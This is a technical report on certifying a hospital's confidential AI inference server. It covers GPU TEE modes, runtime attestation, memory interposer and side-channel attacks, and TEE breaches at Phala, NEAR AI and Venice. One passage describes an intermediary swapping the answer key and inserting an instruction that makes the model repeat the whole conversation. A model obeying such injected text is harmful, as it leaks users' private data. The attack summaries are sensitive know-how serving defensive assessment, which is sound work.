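NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its Hopper generation of GPUs. Yin and Wang describe three stages since then. In the first, each protected customer had one GPU with no links to others, so a model had to fit on that GPU or run slowly. In the second, NVIDIA added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one customer a whole set of connected GPUs. This mode treats the links between the GPUs as private because no other customer is using them. It wastes capacity if the customer needs only two GPUs from a set of eight.

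On a Blackwell B300 server, the cloud company can divide the eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and give each group to a different protected customer. The groups share the switches that connect the GPUs. Setting up a group takes 10 to 20 seconds.

Yin and Wang tested some of these arrangements. Two GPUs in one confidential virtual machine exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, far faster than the encrypted transfers between the processor and a GPU. When two customers had two GPUs each, neither could see the other's. Two customers with four GPUs each also passed GPU attestation, but a software problem kept them from running calculations at the time. A bug in the host's software blocked tests of a full group of eight, the size the hospital's server needs. NVIDIA says it supports this size, and Asad and Grunseid ran a model on eight protected B200 GPUs.

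The next improvement is likely to be TDISP, a standard that lets a confidential virtual machine check a device and then give it direct access to protected memory. Data would no longer have to pass through the slow encrypted buffer that current servers use. As of May 2026, mainstream software did not yet support TDISP.

### What the customer still cannot verify

A program called Fabric Manager runs on the host and controls the switches between the GPUs. It sets up the groups and programs the routing tables, which determine where data can travel. The customer can verify its own virtual machine, the attestation and protected mode of each GPU, and the connections visible from inside the virtual machine. According to Yin and Wang, the customer can't verify which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the cloud company configured it, or what is in the routing tables.

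So the hospital still has to trust the cloud company with part of the system that handles the weights and the records. If a switch sends data to the wrong place, the encryption between GPUs should keep it unreadable, but the attestation wouldn't reveal the mistake. The developer rents all eight GPUs and no other customer shares the switches, which removes the risk from other customers.

Fabric Manager can also fail by accident. During the tests, it sometimes kept outdated information about the groups, which caused errors in customers' virtual machines.

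Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a protected virtual machine that customers can check and having it sign the routing tables. Until someone does this, a certificate for the server should list Fabric Manager as part of the trusted computing base, and an examiner should inspect its version and settings at the data center. MITRE's section on GPU attestation is guidance only, because methods differ between manufacturers and are still changing, so the certifier has no agreed procedure to cite for the GPUs.

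### A week after start-up

An attacker might break in through a bug in the loader several days after the server starts. Repeating the start-up check won't necessarily reveal this. The hospital can send a new nonce to confirm that the attestation is freshly signed, but if the measurements in it cover only what the server loaded at the start, they'll be the same as before the break-in.

MITRE's draft, written with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary, responds by collecting new evidence while the server runs, every 60 seconds by default. A monitoring program hashes important kernel tables and checks the loaded kernel modules against an approved list. It also watches for unexpected programs and outgoing connections. Each check produces a pass, an alert or a failure. An alert lets the operator refine the rules for normal behavior without shutting down the server.

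The evidence can run to gigabytes and may reveal private details, so a program inside the TEE or next to it evaluates the evidence and sends out only a signed result. Several rules make these results harder to fake:

- Each result has a higher number than the last, so an attacker can't replay an old pass.
- If the server sends nothing for two intervals, normally two minutes, this counts as a failure.
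- After a reboot, the server has to go through the whole check again.
- A copy of each result goes into a public transparency log, where anyone can compare it with the one the customer received.

When a server fails, the key service revokes its keys, and the operator replaces the server instead of repairing it. Revocation can't recover data that an attacker has already copied. Over a 10-gigabit connection, an attacker could copy 75 gigabytes a minute and would need about three minutes to steal a 229-gigabyte model, so a check every 60 seconds might interrupt the theft. But a patient's record is so small that an attacker could copy it almost immediately.

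Spina and colleagues adapt the checks to AI. Weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes and would take a long time to hash at start-up, so the server instead uses encryption that makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the file. The server also hashes the files that contain system prompts and safety filters. For monitoring changes in the model's own behavior, the draft only leaves a place to connect outside tools and doesn't yet define what evidence they should supply. The usual measurements also miss code that AI software written in Python can load while running.

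The draft describes other gaps in the monitoring. An attacker who controls the kernel can redirect some of its functions without changing the tables that the monitor hashes. Someone could also hide stolen data in a permitted connection, or change a value in memory to make an ordinary user an administrator, without necessarily triggering an alarm.

The hospital would see only a summary of the results. The developer would see the details and set the rules for normal behavior, so the hospital would depend on the developer for this part of the check. An outside examiner could reduce that dependence by reviewing the rules.

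The draft framework's "Hardware" profile checks only the trusted execution environment (TEE) and its firmware. The "Workload" profile also checks the loaded software, and only the "Full" profile includes monitoring while the server runs. Because a seller could follow the framework using only the "Hardware" profile, a certificate that mentions the framework should name the profile used.

If the framework matures, it could help certifiers between inspections by letting a server issue signed statements that it meets particular technical requirements. Any failure would cancel all the statements at once. But version 0.9.6, from May 2026, was a draft for public comment, and the open-source reference implementation had not yet been released.

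### The Weight Custody Manifest

The hospital might later ask to run the model in its own server room. The developer would then have to send the weights there, with only a contract to prevent copying. OPAQUE has released an open standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest. The developer signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving server proves that it meets them. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

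The exchange follows most of the procedure above. It includes a single-use challenge and attestations from the processor and, if the conditions require it, the GPU. The key service also checks for revoked certificates.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Outsiders can try a developer preview, which includes a specification, a Python software kit and a public suite of 91 tests in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10 tests).

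Passing all 91 tests is weak evidence about a real server, since a developer could presumably do it on a laptop that has no TEE. According to Help Net Security, the suite uses made-up certificates instead of the chip makers' and skips the cryptographic checks on GPUs. The introductory demonstration runs the key service and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with simulated evidence and a placeholder key.

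The suite is still useful for finding mistakes in the logic, such as a key service that accepts an old challenge. For the hospital's server, a certifier would have to repeat the tests on the actual processor and all eight GPUs. The tests should include cases that ought to fail, such as an altered settings file, a revoked certificate or one GPU with protection switched off. Even then, the result would hold only if nobody had stolen a chip's signing key.

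## Testing the hardware against physical and side-channel attacks

Researchers have already stolen such keys from Intel processors. Three attacks published in autumn 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, use cheap equipment fitted inside a server to access protected memory. All three exploit the way server processors encrypt that memory.

### Why repeated ciphertext gives data away

Anyone who taps the connection between the processor and the memory modules sees a TEE's data only as ciphertext (encrypted data). On current Intel and AMD servers, the ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the memory address. The same data therefore looks different at different addresses, but writing it to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this a major root cause of the attacks.

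Suppose a program uses three blocks of memory for the results of three medical tests, and reuses the same blocks for every patient. An attacker sees these ciphertexts, shortened here to two characters:

| Record | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial record, all results negative | 7c | e1 | 40 |
| Patient A | 7c | 93 | 40 |
| Patient B | 7c | e1 | d8 |

If the attacker submitted the trial record, they know that 7c, e1 and 40 mean "negative" in those blocks. They can therefore read both records without the key and see that patient A tested positive on the second test and patient B on the third.

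Real blocks hold 16 bytes, and text that long rarely repeats exactly at the same address. The method works best on data with few possible values. Signing software often produces such data because it works through its secret key a few bits at a time, fetching one of a small set of prepared values for each group of bits. An observer who learns to recognize the encrypted values can piece together the key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered an Intel key by watching the processor sign a single attestation.

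Better encryption of the data would not hide the memory addresses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could track which parts of memory a protected program used, because the addresses travelled unencrypted between the processor and memory.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines on the main processor. SGX, an older Intel technology, protects part of one application.

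| Attack | Protection attacked | Memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key for signing SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from software in an AMD confidential virtual machine |

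WireTap only observes memory traffic. According to Intel, it builds a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data, much as in the example above. Battering RAM interferes with memory by making two addresses lead to the same place, which gives the attacker a second way into a protected area. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace.

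TEE.fail matters most for the hospital because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6. The attack extracted the key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", the best in Intel's attestation system. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still capture it.

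Besides physical access, the attacker needs control of the host's operating system, which a dishonest cloud administrator already has. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer whose company uses TEEs, puts TEE.fail at about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* calls it a three-minute attack. A certifier planning how quickly guards must respond should use the lower figure. Tapping server memory has also become much cheaper. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the price at around $170,000.

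### How a stolen processor key defeats the GPU check

NVIDIA's protected mode relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, and only the processor's attestation shows that this virtual machine is protected.

With a stolen Intel key, an attacker can run the loader on an unprotected machine and sign a false report that the loader is running in a TEE with the approved measurements. To pass the GPU check, the attacker forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine protected GPU on another computer and sends back its answer. Every signature is valid, so the key service releases the weights to a machine that the attacker can read freely. Chuang and colleagues did this with a program for querying a language model. The program passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection, although they hadn't broken anything in the GPU.

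The key can come from another server with an accepted type of processor, so a dishonest administrator could buy one used, extract its key at home and use the key to forge reports at work. The hospital's claim about its administrators assumes that nobody has stolen a signing key, and a certifier can no longer accept that assumption without a further safeguard.

### New attacks on processors in 2026

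*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that drops selected writes to DDR5 memory. In the earlier example, suppose the attacker drops the write of 93 to block 2 for patient A. The old ciphertext, e1, stays there, and the processor later decrypts it to "negative". The processor detects no error because e1 is valid ciphertext, though out of date. The memory encryption doesn't guarantee that the data is current, a property called freshness.

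The researchers used this to switch a TDX virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestations. The board runs at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the board's cost at under $200 and reports a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

Some recent attacks on AMD processors need no equipment. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one that misdirects the security processor's reads and writes during start-up, so the start-up checks pass even though critical memory protections were never set up. The host can then read and change protected memory or forge attestations. Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, reports that Mior needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware). Skyfall, another attack that can read protected data,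 needs control of only the hypervisor. These attacks are directly relevant to the administrator claim, which assumes that the attacker can control the host's software.

Intel's TDX has had software-only leaks as well. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) found that a malicious virtual machine could potentially read the memory of the TDX module, the software that manages protected machines, one bit at a time by measuring traces left in the processor's cache. In a side-channel attack like this, the attacker deduces secrets from an effect of the computation, such as its timing, instead of reading them directly. Renting all eight GPUs doesn't prevent this attack if the cloud company can start another virtual machine on the same processor. However, chip makers can usually fix such leaks with an update, unlike the interposer attacks.

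### Leaks from GPUs

Most published attacks on GPUs were carried out with confidential computing switched off, so they say little about the hospital's server.

| Study | Hardware | Confidential mode | What leaked or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | H100 | On | Control messages' metadata, and possibly transfer sizes |
| Song, Cao and colleagues | Workstation GPUs | Off | Length of a model's answer, and whether it refused |
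| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200, divided between users | Off | Type of model and length of prompt |
| GPUThor | Older workstation GPUs | Off | Isolation between a program and the host |

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) is the exception. The team intercepted messages between a confidential virtual machine and one H100. The contents of the control messages were encrypted, but most of their metadata was not. A dishonest host could tell what kind of operation was under way, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. Large memory transfers also took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. The team did not extract any weights or prompts, and couldn't assess the route used by ordinary AI programs because NVIDIA's software for it is closed. A certifier could ask NVIDIA to show that code to a laboratory under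 a non-disclosure agreement.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment simulating two customers who rent separate GPUs in one server. One customer timed its own memory reads, which slowed down when the other's model was writing to the same memory system. For models with up to 14 billion parameters, the length of the slowdown had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the length of the answer. It also revealed refusals with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy, provided the model's refusals were shorter than its answers. The attack failed on about a third of fresh runs and on a production serving system that moved its data in bursts. Putting the customers on separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the signal, as did making the victim's memory use look the same whatever it was doing.

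*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied a GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU, with the GPU divided between users in separate containers. One user could estimate the length of another's prompt to within about five tokens on average. NVIDIA replied that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak was coarse and untrusted customers don't share the NVLink connection. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't need a shared connection.

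GPUThor is an attack that corrupts GPU memory by repeatedly reading neighboring rows until stored bits flip. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, it gave an ordinary program full control of the host even with error correction turned on, which NVIDIA had recommended as a defense. It affects four workstation cards, which use a different type of memory from the H100.

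None of these results is a reason to reject the hospital's GPUs. The developer rents the whole server, so no other customer has a GPU in it. But a certifier should repeat the timing tests with confidential mode on, since encrypting data doesn't by itself hide how long a computation takes.

### Whose job is physical security?

The chip makers regard the interposer attacks as outside what they promised to protect against. Intel doesn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as official vulnerabilities, citing a 2021 paper in which it said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned fix for TEE.fail, for the same reason. NVIDIA's exclusion is narrower. According to Gu and colleagues,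 its threat model includes an attacker who tampers with the connection between the processor and the GPU, but excludes one who opens the GPU's package to probe the memory inside.

Schneier, a security expert, disagrees with excluding physical attacks from the threat model. Physical access, he writes, is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". KU Leuven says the technology is meant to shield data even from the cloud provider but doesn't fully do so. Chuang and colleagues attribute the problem to makers relying on the data center operator for physical security, while many customers buy TEEs so that they won't have to trust the operator. Specialists have also read the exclusion differently. Gu and colleagues, most of whom work for IBM, describe the processor makers' threat model as including attackers with physical access to the host.

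The hardware makers published their exclusions, so the accusation that they broke a promise in their technical documents is weak. The accusation is stronger against sellers who tell a hospital that "not even the cloud company" can read its records. The cloud company owns the building and so has physical access to the machines. Read carefully, Intel's documents support the sellers' claim only for the cloud company's software.

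### Guarded data centers

Guards and locks are the main protection today. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centers. It would be hard for an intruder to bring equipment past all of these, install it and leave with the results without anyone noticing.

This is a good defense against outsiders, but researchers at KU Leuven suggest that attackers could include maintenance staff, who have a legitimate reason to handle memory modules. A government could also order a cloud company to cooperate and forbid it from telling the hospital, and inspecting the locks would not reveal this.

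*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends running sensitive TEEs on machines owned by a neutral party with no reason to attack either side, and suggests cloud companies as natural candidates. If the cloud company also sells its own AI models, however, this arrangement protects the hospital's records better than the developer's weights, which a competitor might want to steal.

A certifier could compare several months of door records with work orders, check that two people attend any work on memory, and open a sample of servers to look for extra parts in the memory slots. It could also hire someone to try to get in unannounced. The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues goes further and puts the servers in shielded racks.

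### Proof of who manages the machine

Attestation shows that a processor is genuine, but not which building it is in. In Sakurai's scheme, TEE Anchor, an organization reads the unique number in each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. The verifier then checks that the number in the attestation matches the one in the certificate, which took about five extra milliseconds. A report forged with a key from an administrator's home server would fail this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the home server's number.

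Several versions of this idea exist. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements do much the same for Intel processors, and AMD lets registered cloud companies use a special signing key. An alliance called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm where machines are, which is hard to do for many machines. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compared the large clouds, Google's standard confidential virtual machines had no such signed statement, though Google was reportedly working on one.

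The developer could also do without a scheme and enter the rented server's number in the key service's policy, but then the cloud company couldn't move the model to another server without asking the developer. Chuang and colleagues mention such lists as the more restrictive option.

Both approaches fail if someone opens a server on the list, since a key stolen from it would carry the right number. The signature is also trustworthy only if the organization is honest about its own buildings. A certifier could take the list to the data center and match a sample of the numbers to machines. The certifier should also check that the organization revokes the certificates of servers it sells or retires.

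### Tamper-resistant enclosures

A sealed enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it would protect a server even from the people who run the building. Banks and others already use small cryptographic devices built this way. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting an AI chip, its memory and a second processor inside one such enclosure. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would wipe the secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

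No such product exists for the hospital to rent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) found only four devices with the top physical rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic equipment, and none was an AI accelerator. To earn that rating for an accelerator, designers would have to fit the protective enclosure around much larger hardware and still remove the heat.

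This remedy would be the easiest for a certifier to test, because FIPS 140 already has a certification process. A laboratory could drill, cut and freeze sample enclosures and confirm that the keys are erased each time. On site, an inspector would check that the seals are intact and that the alarm still has power when the server is unplugged.

### Memory encryption with freshness and integrity

Processor makers could remove the weakness itself. If the encryption mixed in a number that changed with every write, the same test result would produce new ciphertext each time, and the attacker's dictionary would be useless. An integrity check would detect altered ciphertext, but it wouldn't catch DDRop unless it also checked that the ciphertext was the latest version, because old ciphertext was valid when the processor wrote it. To check this, the processor has to keep a record of which version is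 current in a place the attacker can't change.

Intel once sold processors for personal computers whose memory encryption ensured freshness, meaning that they could detect when an attacker had replaced data in memory with an older copy. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this protection on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Some recent Xeons have an optional integrity mode, which Intel says adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but the DDRop paper reports that TDX's encryption still lacks freshness. Intel has told researchers that it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update.

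New processors may take years. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to add protected connections to devices, better attestation and new cryptography to TDX. These additions would help with other problems.

Current server processors would fail two tests that a certifier could use. In the first, a laboratory writes the same data to the same address twice and checks that the ciphertext changes. In the second, it puts an old block of ciphertext back in memory and checks that the processor refuses to use it.

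### Revoking stolen keys

When a processor's key is stolen, the chip maker can revoke the key's certificate. NVIDIA's standard GPU check looks up each certificate in the company's online revocation service. Sakurai warns that a chip maker may take some time to act on a report and argues that the organization managing the machine should be able to withdraw its own endorsement immediately.

Sometimes a compromised processor has to be replaced. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. The keys for newer firmware come from the same secret, so updating the firmware would not stop an attacker who has it.

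Revocation depends on someone noticing the theft, so it is more useful for limiting the damage than for supporting a claim about physical attacks. A certifier could revoke a test certificate and measure how long the key service keeps accepting it. The certifier should also disconnect the revocation service and confirm that the key service then refuses requests, because an attacker who controls the network could cut that connection too.

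### The hospital's second claim

For the claim about an attacker who can open the server, the certifier would find this:

| Evidence | Result on a current server |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of the processor and memory | Fail, on both Intel and AMD |
| Laboratory tests of the GPU's own memory | Outside NVIDIA's threat model |
| Encrypted links between the GPUs | Present on Blackwell, according to Asad and Grunseid; missing on the H100, according to Chrapek and colleagues |
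| Tamper detection that erases keys | No certified enclosure for AI accelerators |
| Custody records | The certifier can check them |

The certifier should refuse the claim because of the first failure alone. Even if the GPUs are secure, the records and the weights both pass through the main processor's memory before reaching them.

It could still certify the fallback claim about the building, worded like this:

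> Nobody can open the server without the data center's operator detecting it. After any opening or unplanned shutdown, the developer's key service withholds the key to the weights until an inspector from outside the cloud company examines the server. The claim assumes the operator does not help the attacker.

The second sentence is needed because guards may not be able to respond within three minutes. Technicians normally fit memory with the power off, and after a restart the loader has to request the key again, which gives the developer a chance to stop the attack before any weights or records return to memory. An examiner can test the rule by unplugging the server. The rule causes downtime, so the hospital would need a second server or another way of working in the meantime.

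The administrator claim also needs to change. The certifier should require the key service and the hospital's computer to accept only the processor whose number an inspector has read on site, rather than assume that nobody has stolen a signing key. For an Intel server, the owner should also reset the processor's identity when installing it, in case someone extracted a key before delivery. For an AMD server, the certifier would need evidence that the installed firmware stops Mior and Skyfall.

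Finally, both claims concern reading the record and the answer, but a timing leak might reveal only the answer's length. This would matter little for most diagnoses. If the hospital considers the length sensitive, the developer could make every request take the same amount of time, and the certificate could then cover length as well.

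## Checking the software and configuration that attestation leaves open

Even if the chips in the hospital's server are sound and nobody has stolen a signing key, a valid attestation doesn't rule out a bug in the approved code. It also doesn't show that every record goes to a machine running that code.

In November 2026, serious faults came to light at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, three companies that sell access to AI models running in TEEs. None involved breaking a chip. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) examines all three cases. Miller had earlier reviewed Venice's system without finding its flaw.

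### Phala: a server in bypass mode

An experiment by the security company Dragos led to the disclosures about Phala. From July to November, its researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services. The prompts contained unique web addresses and fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account, so if someone used a key, the researchers could tell which prompt had been read. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three providers showed signs of leaking customers' data, and that none knew until the researchers told them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* adds that thieves tested some of the keys within hours.

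OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many AI providers, then removed three of those providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) doesn't name them. Miller's list differs from the one in ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, but both include Phala.

According to ENTER.CO, Phala said an attacker had compromised a server handling requests for one DeepSeek model on October 21 and 22, and possibly until November 8. The attacker also took application credentials from the affected virtual machines. Miller writes that the TEE should have stopped this attack, but the server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also needed access through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Customers who checked a valid attestation from a properly configured machine would have learned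 nothing about requests that went to this one.

Phala had received warnings. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that some of its production traffic passed through software left in bypass mode. In May, the public registry *Is private inference real yet?* had found a related fault in the models that Phala hosted itself. These models ran on a development operating system image that included a login server, and a start-up script installed the operator's login key, so the operator could log in. Two of the models still passed the registry's checks on the processor's signature, the nonce and the GPU, and the attestation accurately described this configuration.

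Phala said it was strengthening its controls and advised affected users to replace any passwords or keys they had put in prompts. It also lost most of its traffic. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day but sent nothing after November 11.

### NEAR AI: a vulnerable program inside the TEE

Before its breach, NEAR AI told customers that its TEEs prevented anyone outside them, including NEAR itself, from accessing their prompts, and that customers could check the proof independently. NEAR AI ran its models with SGLang, an open-source program whose control route for updating model weights could also run code hidden in the data sent to it. SGLang's operators are supposed to protect this route with an administrator password, but Miller found that NEAR AI's settings had never included one. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker exploited a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy,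 and ran malicious code on a server.

The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) summarizes the company's incident report. On November 8, the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also reached an internal system left over from a discontinued chat feature and downloaded account details for about 100 users. From an older system without confidential computing, the attacker took the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. Logs also exposed two customers' access keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored private chats or uploaded files.

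The attestation could not reveal the danger because the vulnerable program was part of the approved software. NEAR AI acknowledged that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

Teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had nearly found the attack route. It had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control routes had no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked access to them from the internet. It missed both the route that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. Orca Security had also found flaws in other SGLang features that let anyone who could reach them over a network run code without logging in.

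NEAR AI paused its cloud service, patched all its inference servers, replaced the exposed credentials and took the private chat feature offline. It said it would now examine the software inside and around the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

### Venice: a replaceable encryption key

Venice passes customers' encrypted prompts to TEEs run by companies such as NEAR AI and Phala. With each prompt, the customer's program sends a public key for encrypting the answer. In the format Venice uses, this key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites the field that contains it.

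If the hospital used this format, a dishonest intermediary could do the following:

1. The hospital encrypts a record for the TEE and attaches its own public key for the answer.
2. The intermediary replaces the hospital's key with one of its own.
3. The TEE decrypts the record, runs the model and encrypts the diagnosis with the intermediary's key.
4. The intermediary reads the diagnosis, encrypts it again with the hospital's key and sends it on.

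The hospital would receive a normal answer. A security researcher known as KTibow described this flaw in November and noted that it could expose more than the latest answer. Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat the whole conversation, then read the model's reply. Miller says that an insider or intruder at Venice could exploit the flaw, but does not report any known theft.

Attestation did not reveal the problem, because the TEE was genuine and ran the expected code. In its May snapshot, *Is private inference real yet?* gave only one of its 22 entries, a Venice model, an overall pass on the automated checks. According to the registry, a pass alone does not show that a service is private.

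Putting the answer key inside the encrypted part of the request fixes such a flaw. The customer's program could also stop inserted instructions by sealing the whole conversation as a unit, so that the TEE would reject any additions.

### Who had audited these systems

All three companies' protected services rely on dstack, open-source software for running programs in TEEs. According to Miller, its only professional audit was zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), and nobody had professionally audited the rest of the software. Miller also knew of no private inference company with a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) that covered these systems.

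Two consultants audited dstack in about three weeks. They reviewed some of its basic libraries and the operating system images, but not SGLang, NEAR AI's proxy or Venice's message format. They recommended further audits of the key service and the library that checks attestations. Until January 2026, that library had a flaw that let attackers forge the evidence it was supposed to check.

Volunteers did most of the other work. They usually collect a service's attestations and look for ways the operator could change what runs without the change appearing in them. This works well for catching a dishonest operator but less well for finding ordinary bugs in approved code. The registry's grades have the same limitation. In May the registry ranked NEAR AI above Phala, mainly because NEAR AI published changes to its software, but attackers broke into both.

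Four volunteer reviews of Venice since March had missed the replaceable key, although they all looked at the same code. If four reviewers worked independently and each had a 50% chance of spotting a flaw, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. These reviews were less independent, since one person wrote two of them. Their tools can also share faults: a Phala program that checks attestation results from Intel and NVIDIA didn't verify the signatures on them, and the registry's own checks inherited this fault.

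Open source code helped in these cases because KTibow could examine Venice's system without asking permission, and anyone could read teemoon's warning about the missing password. But the Venice flaw lasted through about eight months of public review, and NEAR AI's control routes still had no password roughly three months after teemoon noticed. Publishing code lets outsiders inspect it, but doesn't ensure that anyone checks the right part or that the company acts on what they find.

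WhatsApp's private AI service shows what a commissioned audit can add. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, fully fixed 16, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The public audit report gives Meta's reason for leaving each one. The auditors may have been more skilled than the volunteers, but Meta also had to respond to every finding before launch.

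The hospital's certifier should therefore treat open source code as a starting point for its own review. It should also read the volunteers' reports and ask the developer how it responded to each warning in them.

### Tracing every path to plaintext

The certifier could begin by sending an invented patient record to the system and listing every place where someone could read it unencrypted. These places include backup servers, monitoring programs and old systems still connected to the new ones. For each place, the certifier should record which key decrypts the data, who supplies it and how the program checks that it is the right key. The certifier should then do the same for the system's answer and the model's weights.

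Tracing where the answer goes would have exposed the Venice flaw. A tester could sit between the hospital and the TEE, replace the answer key, and check whether the TEE uses the replacement or refuses the request, as it should.

Requests don't always follow the intended route, so a diagram of it isn't enough. The AI provider Novita said a routing mistake had sent some customers' requests to another company, MiniMax, between May 28 and November 11. To look for such leaks, the certifier could use Dragos's method, which is to put unique web addresses and fake login keys in test records and watch for anyone using them. OpenRouter is adapting the method for regular checks of its providers.

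A hit isn't necessarily a theft. MiniMax explained that its security software had extracted web addresses from some prompts and automatically visited them. The hospital would still want to know about such a visit, because it would mean that something outside the TEE had read the record. The absence of hits is weaker evidence, because a careful thief could copy the records without touching the bait.

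### Settings outside the measurement

A measured program can behave differently if the operator changes its settings. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system loaded some settings after the hardware had measured it. A malicious Meta employee could have used one of them to load extra code that copied messages to another server, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now restricts what these settings can contain and checks for known dangerous ones.

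Attestation also did not measure the hardware description that the host gives a virtual machine. A dishonest host could have invented a device with access to protected memory, and the virtual machine would have let that device read messages or keys. Meta responded with a custom start-up program that verifies the description.

Encrypting the settings doesn't necessarily protect them from changes. In dstack, the application's owner encrypts secret settings with a public key before giving them to the host. But the host can obtain the same key and substitute different settings encrypted with it. zkSecurity noted that dstack limits the damage by accepting only settings whose names are on a measured list. The host could still change their values. For example, if the hospital's loader accepted the address of a log server this way, the cloud company could direct the logs to itself.

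The certifier should ask for a list of every file, variable and hardware description that the host supplies, then change each one in turn. Either the measurement should change or the loader should reject the new value. If neither happens, the certifier has to work out what a dishonest operator could do with that setting. The developer could avoid most of this work by building fixed settings into the measured image.

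Some facts in an attestation also need a second source. WhatsApp's client originally relied on the firmware's own report of its security patch level. Old, compromised firmware could report a false one, so the client now checks the patch level in AMD's signed certificate instead.

### Debug and administrator routes

If the approved build includes a login server, as Phala's development images did, the operator can log in to every server that passes attestation. *Is private inference real yet?* noted that Phala could have prevented this by switching to the production image, which has no login server.

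Production images can also contain leftover programs. zkSecurity found some in dstack's production image that could open a login screen. They didn't run by default, but an attacker who started one through another flaw might have gained full control without changing the measurements. Phala responded by hardening the image further.

The certifier should try to log in to the server in every way its software supports, and call every control function without a password. It should repeat these tests from inside the proxy, as if an attacker had already broken through. NEAR AI would have failed that test as early as August. The safest course is to remove control functions that nobody needs. The hospital's loader reads its weights once, at start-up, so it does not need to accept new ones while running.

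Management systems outside the server need the same tests. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes an earlier incident, in June, in which an attacker used a flaw in the company's cloud management interface to add a malicious start-up script to some customers' protected machines. The script may have read the machines' decrypted settings. Phala fixed the flaw and told those customers to replace those machines and any secrets stored in their settings.

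### Updates and logs

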